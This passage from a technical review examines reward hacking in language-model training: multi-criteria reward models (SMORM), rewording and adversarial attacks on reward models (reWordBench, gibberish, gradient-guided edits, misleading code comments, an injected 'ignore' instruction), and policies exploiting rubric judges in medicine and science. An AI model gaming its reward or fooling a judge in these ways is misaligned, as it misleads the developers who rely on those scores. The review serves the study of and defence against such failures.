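Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of human ratings for another answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. The two terms can use different prompts and answers, so a team can combine a large set of comparisons with a small set of ratings.

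In SMORM, both losses adjust the backbone, which ArmoRM kept frozen. If the backbone's vectors separated preferred answers from rejected ones mostly by length, the second loss would stay high, because length alone doesn't predict how people rate correctness.

Zhang and colleagues compute the reward in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the preference head, SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the scores of both heads. SMORM-F is the simplest to use because it doesn't need the attribute head after training. With HelpSteer2's criteria, a higher verbosity score raises the SMORM-L reward because the mean is unweighted, whereas the dataset's creators gave verbosity a negative weight in their own total.

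On ordinary benchmarks, the ratings and the comparisons seem to help each other. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with a gate like ArmoRM's scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM, after training on about 20,000 rated examples, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400. This suggests that comparisons can make up for many missing ratings, though it isn't proof, because the two have different base models.

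### A search on unfamiliar prompts

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues built every reward model on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google that they also used as the policy. They took the comparisons from Skywork's set of about 80,000 pairs and the ratings from HelpSteer2, keeping only the ratings for answers that also appeared in the Skywork set. SMORM was therefore trained on the same text as a plain preference model, with additional labels for some of it.

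The prompts for the search came from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. PPO used 20,000 of them with the KL penalty set to zero, and best-of-n used 1,000 held-out prompts with $n$ from 1 to 405. The reference score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

The SMORM paper compares its method with two earlier defences against reward hacking, GRM and ODIN, and with a simple combination of two models. GRM adds a text-generation loss to the preference loss. ODIN trains separate scores for quality and length. The combination averages the scores of a preference model and an attribute model that were trained separately. The paper reports the results only as curves, so the table gives the direction of the reference score but not its size.

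| Reward model | Reference score under PPO | Reference score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Two separate models, averaged | Rose, above GRM and ODIN | Above GRM and ODIN, below the plain preference model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Highest | Highest |

GRM and ODIN each failed under one kind of search, PPO or best-of-n, but not the other, so a team that had tested only one kind could have drawn the wrong conclusion about GRM or ODIN. The rankings imply that the plain preference model did better under best-of-n than both of these methods, which were designed to prevent reward hacking.

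The averaged pair shows that more criteria can make a reward worse. On its own, a 2-billion-parameter attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8% on RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%. Suppose one scorer has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality and another 0.1, with equal spread and unrelated errors. Their average has a correlation of 0.48, so adding the weak scorer lowers the correlation by a fifth. SMORM-F avoids this because the attribute ratings influence the vectors during training but add no noise to the final score.

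Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' answers with SMORM's attribute head to see what each policy had learned. With the plain preference model, the policy's scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM-F, all five rose. The first result is more convincing, because the attribute head shares a backbone with SMORM-F and may overrate the same answers that SMORM-F does.

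### How much of the gain comes from the ratings

The plain preference model also failed on familiar prompts. When the team trained it on Unified-Feedback and ran PPO on prompts from the same dataset, the reference score rose slowly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This run used only 20,000 training comparisons and a different dataset from the unfamiliar-prompt run, so comparing the two can't show how much the unfamiliar prompts added to the failure.

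In a separate test of distribution shift alone, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and measured how often the models ranked existing pairs of answers correctly. No policy was optimized against the reward models. HHH-Alignment tests whether a scorer prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench covers multi-turn conversations.

| Test pairs | Plain preference model | GRM | SMORM-F |
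|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, the training source | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

SMORM-F gained 3.9 points over the plain model on familiar data, 9.8 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons, the gains were 4.1, 7.1 and 3.9 points, respectively. Adding ratings helped on unfamiliar pairs, but not consistently more than on familiar ones, so SMORM-F may be a better scorer in general rather than especially resistant to distribution shift.

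In this test, SMORM-F also trained on HelpSteer2's human-rated answers, which the plain model lacked, so some of its lead could come from the additional data rather than from scoring several criteria. A smaller experiment avoids that problem by turning the ratings in UltraFeedback into comparisons, so that both models learned from the same answers. Both were built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The plain preference model scored 52.9% on RewardBench and SMORM-F scored 56.4%. The 3.5-point difference is probably the cleanest evidence that separate ratings carry useful information that a comparison discards, though both scores are low.

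### A guarantee that depends on agreement between criteria

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM-F does about as well as SMORM-M. Let $r_{\text{pref}}$ be the preference head's score and $\bar r_{\text{attr}}$ the mean of the attribute scores. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$\bar r_{\text{attr}}(x,y) \ge c\, r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

An answer with a high preference score can't have a very low average across the criteria. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the minimum average rises with the preference score, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the part of the attribute scores that is unrelated to preference. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a preference score of 4 guarantees an average of at least 1, and a score of 2 guarantees at least 0. These are only minimums, so the answer with the higher preference score doesn't necessarily have the higher average.

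The paper doesn't measure $\varepsilon$. In the proof, $\varepsilon$ can be very large if the backbone's vectors hardly vary in some direction, which is common in vectors with thousands of entries. If it is so large that the floor lies far below any score the model gives in practice, the floor guarantees nothing. The floor also applies to predicted ratings, so it doesn't protect against an answer that both heads score too highly.

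The theorem's key assumption is that the covariances between the criteria and the preference score add up to at least zero. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption natural, since people usually prefer answers that are better on most counts. In HelpSteer2, the other four ratings all correlate positively with helpfulness.

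The assumption constrains only the sum of the covariances, so one criterion can still get worse. For example, users of an app that writes jokes about their friends might tend to prefer crueller jokes. The covariances with preference could be 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for clarity and −0.4 for politeness. They add up to 0.4, so the theorem applies, but a policy can raise the preference score and the average while becoming ruder. If the covariance for politeness were −0.9, the sum would be −0.1 and the assumption would fail. The same derivation would then give a negative $c$, and a higher preference score would lower the floor.

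The paper's own figures show that the sign of the summed rating differences can depend on the kind of answers compared. RM-Bench separates pairs in which the better answer is more detailed from pairs in which it is more concise. Zhang and colleagues trained an attribute model without a preference head and recorded its five predicted ratings for each answer in a pair. The average differences between the better and the worse answer add up to +0.93 when the better answer is detailed and −0.21 when it is concise. An unweighted sum of the five criteria therefore favoured the worse answer, on average, when the better one was concise. After joint training with 40,000 comparisons, the sum on those pairs was +1.00. These figures are predictions, not human ratings, but they give reason not to assume that the sum will be positive.

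The proof also treats the backbone's vectors as fixed, so the same lower bound would hold if a team trained a plain preference model, froze it and fitted an attribute head afterwards. The theorem therefore describes how two heads on one backbone are related, and can't explain why training them together made the preference head harder to exploit.

By a second theorem, both heads should make smaller errors when trained jointly, because two kinds of labels carry more information about a shared backbone than one kind does. The theorem requires a single backbone that suits both kinds of labels perfectly, but a real model may have to compromise. When the attribute loss had ten times the weight of the preference loss, SMORM-F scored slightly below the plain preference model on RewardBench. Across the middle of the range of weights tested, both heads beat their separately trained counterparts.

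### When the reference score is another reward model

The PPO and best-of-n results all depend on the 7-billion-parameter reference scorer. It is larger than the 2-billion-parameter proxies and was trained on the dataset that supplied the test prompts, so if its score falls while the proxy's rises, that is good evidence of a problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people and models that labelled Skywork and Unified-Feedback may have had different preferences. A policy that satisfied Skywork's labellers would then score lower by the standards of Unified-Feedback's.

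A rising reference score is weaker evidence of success because the reference scorer was also trained on comparisons and may, like the proxies, give higher scores to longer or more confident-sounding answers.

The choice of base model may also have hidden some failures. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward models built on Mistral 7B, neither the plain preference model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. They describe Mistral as the stronger model, and that alone could explain the result. But the reference scorer is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so the proxy and the reference probably shared more errors in those runs. A reference scorer built on a different model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

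The team also asked GPT-4o to compare answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. It preferred the answers from policies trained with SMORM-F in 75.7% of comparisons with those trained on the plain preference model and 69.5% with those trained on GRM. GPT-4o has no direct connection to the Unified-Feedback labels, so the agreement is useful. However, the team told it to rate "level of detail" along with helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may also have rewarded length, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

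### Same meaning, different wording

A milder test than unfamiliar prompts is to keep the content and change only its wording or layout. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts and answer pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They counted how often ten highly ranked reward models still preferred the better answer.

Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, automatic paraphrases, and text converted to speech and back. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for three of the models, where guessing would score 50%.

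| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Automatic paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Good answer quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
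| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Good code marked "# bad" and bad code marked "# good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

Size gave little protection. The 70-billion-parameter model lost ten points on paraphrases and a third of its accuracy when letters were replaced with lookalikes, which a human reader wouldn't notice. High accuracy on the original wording didn't guarantee robustness either. Of the seven models that return a numerical score, the most accurate on the original text no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

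The mathematics result suggests that some models had learned to rely on the benchmark's answer formatting. In RewardBench, every correct mathematical answer puts the final result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it cut the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. InternLM2 was unaffected. A policy trained on the Skywork model's score could be rewarded simply for putting its final result in a box.

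The changes differ in how well they preserve meaning. Adding spaces doesn't alter it, but Wu and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase both answers, and their manual checks were small. A paraphrase can fix a clumsy sentence in the worse answer or blur a precise one in the better answer, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect real changes in quality. The code comments are deliberately misleading and might also mislead a hurried human reviewer. The lookalike letters and swapped formats are better evidence of a fault in the scorers, since neither gives a reader a reason to prefer a different answer.

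Wu and colleagues also found large changes in raw scores even where ranking accuracy barely fell. These changes matter for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward as well as the order. If two equally good answers get different scores because of their punctuation, the policy learns to use the punctuation that scores higher.

### What training on paraphrases restores

To reduce these losses, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores:

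$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde y))^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ is 10. If the original scores 3.0 and the paraphrase 2.5, the second term adds 2.5 to the loss, more than a rating error of 1.5 points would.

The formula shows a single score to keep the notation simple, but the model predicted HelpSteer2's five ratings and combined them with fixed weights. The version trained without paraphrases was therefore an ordinary multi-criteria reward model, and rewording still lowered its accuracy by 9 to 21 points. Scoring several criteria wasn't enough to make it robust. The experiment has no single-score version trained on the same data, so it can't show whether the five ratings helped at all.

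The table compares the ordinary version with the one trained on paraphrases, using RewardBench's four categories.

| Category | Ordinary: original → reworded | With paraphrases: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that this training roughly halves the accuracy lost to rewording on Chat-Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the reworded pairs rose by 3.6 points. In the safety category, the new version was less accurate on both the original and the reworded pairs. HelpSteer2 has no answers chosen to test safety, so the training could do little to make safety judgements more consistent.

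On Chat-Hard, the method unexpectedly helped most with changes absent from training. The loss from paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), but the average loss from all the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Wu and colleagues regard this transfer as the method's main success. Forcing similar scores for similar answers seems to have made the model less sensitive to surface details in general, but also somewhat worse at telling close answers apart.

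The new version was also better at selecting outputs. With best-of-64 sampling, or after fine-tuning a policy on answers selected that way, a judge preferred its results to the ordinary version's in up to 59% of comparisons. When only answers of nearly equal length were compared, the judge still preferred them in 52% to 58% of cases. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so its preferences may have affected both the paraphrases and the judgments. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used *reWordBench* to compare three other training methods on reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

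### Training against a search

*reWordBench* applies the same changes for every scorer, whereas training pushes a policy toward the errors of the particular model that scores it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested reward models against searches for each model's own errors. It also studied search engines' ranking models, because failure can be measured the same way in both, as a worse text outscoring a better one.

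Each attack starts with a rejected answer and edits it until it outscores the preferred one. At each of up to 512 steps, the search tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16. One attack adds typos and moves or repeats words. Another chooses replacements using the scorer's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the score. A third uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in its score as a failure.

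Searches can also go beyond readable language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that optimised nonsense text outscored GPT-5's answers on the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2.

Tamber and colleagues defended their models by adding such edits to the training data. For an answer $y$ and an edited copy $\tilde y$, the added loss is

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ R(x,\tilde y) - R(x,y)\big)^2.$$

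If a meaningless edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty, since a typo may make an answer worse. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase loss penalises a difference in either direction. The strongest defence overall combined several kinds of edits with small changes to the token embeddings.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

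| Attack | Ordinary training | Paraphrase training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | 93% (98) | 93% (128) | 63% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95% (94) | 94% (118) | 65% (272) |
| Words that fit the context | 99% (49) | 99% (61) | 97% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% |
| *Accuracy on ordinary pairs* | *63.3%* | *62.7%* | *62.9%* |

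Paraphrase training did little here, although it had helped on *reWordBench*. This may be because it mostly corrects errors that appear under ordinary rewording, while a search with thousands of attempts can succeed by finding just one error that the paraphrases didn't cover. The combined training made most attacks much slower, but word swaps that fit the context still succeeded almost every time. Those edits are the closest to what a policy writes, since they keep the text fairly natural.

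Defences against one attack often failed against another. For instance, training on perturbed embeddings made reward models harder to fool with edits but did not reliably protect them against inserted sentences. A developer who tests a reward model only against the attack used to train it will therefore probably overestimate its robustness.

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter versions of these reward models to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. At the same KL penalty, policies trained with the more robust scorers stayed closer to their starting point. Their answers also did slightly better in comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash. The policy from the moderately hardened scorer won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with the weaker of two penalties, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with the stronger one. The rest were ties.

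Together, the smaller drift and the higher win rate suggest that less of the policy's movement came from exploiting errors in the reward model. The smaller drift alone wouldn't prove that reward hacking had decreased, because a policy that learns slowly also stays near its starting point. The evidence still comes from a single judge, a language model that may miss some of the same faults as the reward models.

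The most heavily hardened 8-billion-parameter scorer predicted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, but the judge rated the policy trained with the hardened scorer higher. Choosing the reward model by held-out loss would therefore have led to the weaker policy.

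## Rubric rewards in medicine and science: what the judge misses

The scorers in the two previous sections learned from human ratings or comparisons. A rubric reward does not need this training, but a policy can still exploit it by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or by getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. Recent experiments in medicine and science have measured both problems.

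### Where the method comes from

Researchers first used rubrics to grade chatbots. In 2025 Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of their own so that OpenAI could test this judge. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

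Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used this kind of grading as a training reward. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, their best policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. However, the same judge used in training, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers.

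A good reference answer seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. When the team trained on HealthBench's own prompts, rubrics written by a model that saw a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for the physicians' rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics the model wrote without reference answers.

### How verdicts become a reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, uses a formula that covers both desirable and undesirable properties:

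$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for a property the answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the property in the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the published rubric, slightly shortened, to two invented answers. One calculates the full dose and recommends all of it. The other takes two sentences to recommend 150 mEq and explain the risk of giving more.

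| Property | Weight | Full dose, 780 mEq | Short answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Yes | No |
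| Leaves out the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **10/23 = 0.43** | **10/23 = 0.43** |

The dangerous answer and the safe one get the same reward. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these numbers with fixed weights for each category, which gave the last item almost as much weight as an essential criterion. The safe answer then scores 0.49 and the dangerous one 0.38. But the fourth criterion has two parts, the calculation and a safer dose, and the dangerous answer includes the calculation. If the judge gives credit for that and overlooks the missing safer dose, the dangerous answer scores 0.51, more than the safe one.

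### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a judge makes such mistakes once a policy is training against it. Their 12,519 medical and 19,806 science training prompts came from four public datasets, with automatically generated rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. In each field, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that took no part in training.

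On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge but costs much less to run. Even with 83% agreement, a large share of its credits can be wrong, because the untrained policy fails most criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria it checked. If the policy met about 29% of them, as the panel estimated on a similar sample, roughly three in ten of the judge's credits were wrong before training began.

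To follow these errors during training, the team compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the wrong share of the new credits, by weight:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 for one that the whole panel rejects. An invented example with four criteria shows how it works:

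| Criterion | Weight | Judge at the last checkpoint | Judge now | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| B | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| C | 3 | Not met | Met | 2 |
| D | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |

The new credits are A, B and C, with a total weight of 12. Only A, which has a weight of 5, counts as wrong, so the rate is 5/12, or 42%. D is also a mistake, but it is excluded because it is an old one. If a majority of the panel were enough to reject a credit, C would also count as wrong, and the rate would be 8/12, or 67%.

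### What happened during training

| Field | Weak judge, GPT-4o-mini | Strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the policy's gains between checkpoints came from credit that no panel member would have given. The same happened with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

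The exploitation rate can overstate how much a policy is learning to exploit. A criterion that loses its credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next is counted as new again. Once a policy stops improving, a larger share of its new credits probably comes from these regained criteria, so the rate could rise even if the policy learned no new exploits.

The panel's scores are therefore a useful second measure. In the weak-judge medical run, training at first improved the answers by the panel's standards, raising the policy's reward from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. Further training made them slightly worse, and the panel's reward fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

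HealthBench gave a similar result with a different judge and physicians' criteria. On 1,000 of its prompts, the untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain based on the published scores (the paper's text gives 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The team ran each setting only once, so a repeat might show a larger or smaller drop.

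### Three ways to fool the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. One criterion from their rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

| Type | Share | An answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." (Nothing about dilution.) |
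| The judge fills in what the answer left out | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy." (The judge supplies the cause.) |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several ways." (Right topic, wrong claim.) |

The judge's instructions said to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, except for lists of examples, so giving partial credit violated them. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The team concludes that these are general weaknesses of rubric judging. That may be true, but GPT-5.4 explained every error and a smaller version of it sorted the errors by type, so some of the similarity could come from how those models describe mistakes.

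Physicians also write criteria that bundle separate requirements together. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of them as bundled, while other models flagged as few as 11.4%. Dixit and Hosseini then split each bundle into equally weighted parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores rose by 18.9 points in conversations whose rubrics contained an "all of the following" list, and fell by 8 to 16 points where "at least one of the following" had been enough.

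The ranking of six models didn't change, so bundling does little harm when comparing finished models. It probably matters more in training with GRPO, where a different rule for partial credit can change which answers the policy learns from. Splitting isn't always right either, because a physician who requires both a dose and a warning may intend no credit for the dose alone.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

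A stronger judge reduces these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a problem it didn't solve. They took the final policy from the strong-judge medical run and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

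The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while under 9% goes to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or padded. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about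 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Disclaimers are the clearest case. The policy went from meeting 26% to meeting 60% of the criteria for safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, but its safety rating fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses this result as a case study and notes that boilerplate can satisfy these criteria without any real reasoning about safety.

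The fall in factual correctness is partly an effect of length. When the policy met more of the "contain this" criteria for a prompt, its answer tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The judges' instructions based the rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If a tenth of all claims are false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and gets a 3. A patient might reasonably prefer the shorter answer too, since each false claim can do harm. But the instructions also told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short and fully accurate one, so judging "without the rubric" still involved guidance.

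The trained policy lost in all four runs. In medicine, its overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain the small difference from the table.

### Judge error and rubric omission

A rubric reward can therefore be higher than the answer deserves for two reasons. The first is judge error, such as crediting an answer to the bicarbonate question with the safer dose when it recommends 780 mEq. A more careful judge would avoid this mistake. The second is a gap in the rubric. If an answer gives the right dose but adds an invented drug interaction, even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because none of the seven criteria covers that fault.

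Comparing two judges on the same rubric can reveal judge error, but to find what the rubric omits, a team has to set it aside and ask which answer is better. Another rubric may not be enough. By HealthBench's criteria, the policy trained with the strong judge had improved from 0.214 to 0.316. Yet when the panel rated answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubric, it gave the trained policy 4.41 overall and the original model 4.64. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults than RubricHub does (22.5%), but 76% of it still rewards what an answer contains.

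Omissions may be common even in rubrics that experts write. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, 89% of HealthBench Professional's rubrics lacked some requirement implied by the conversation, according to a majority vote of five models. The exact figure is unreliable because no physician checked those judgments and the models often disagreed about which individual criteria were faulty.

Criteria for faults are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all such criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model can't easily predict what mistakes a policy will make. The HealthBench score might also not reflect all of the criteria's benefit, given what the benchmark mostly rewards.

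*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the policy never optimises the same list twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* limits how much of the material the judge sees, to reduce misleading cues. Both methods can make a rubric harder to exploit, but they do not add missing criteria, and a better rule for combining the scores does not either.

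### What the panel cannot settle

The panel's verdicts determine which credits count as wrong, so its own errors matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
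| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

Measured against human grades, the strong judge is as accurate as the panel. When the two disagree, there is no strong reason to assume that the panel is right, so some of the 15–21% of wrong credits in medicine may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because the experts also found it less accurate and its HealthBench score declined. However, the experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to maximize a judge's score.

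The team calls its exploitation rates a lower bound because a credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it. This guards against an error by one model, but not against all three being too strict. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that physicians scored answers about 7 points higher than model judges did, mainly because physicians more readily accepted that an answer had met a positive criterion. If the same is true here, physicians would accept some of the credits counted as wrong.

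*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they graded. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Half-met criteria are often borderline, so experts may be least likely to agree on the credit a policy gains by half-meeting them.

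Some of that disagreement is avoidable. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would help somewhat, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The result without the rubric is the least certain, because no human experts compared those answers. Three language models, instructed to favour accuracy and concision, preferred the shorter ones. Physicians might agree, or they might value the completeness that the rubric rewarded.

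### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by planting a bias of their own. They kept an ordinary judge's score as the clean reward and added a bonus whenever a second judge found a chosen feature:

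$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature gets 0.9, so it beats a better answer that scores 0.8 without the feature. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the two tasks were HealthBench and VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The team planted four biases in each task, one at a time. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when both the gap between the two rewards and the feature's frequency in top-scoring answers had passed a threshold.

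| Task | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Set phrase such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
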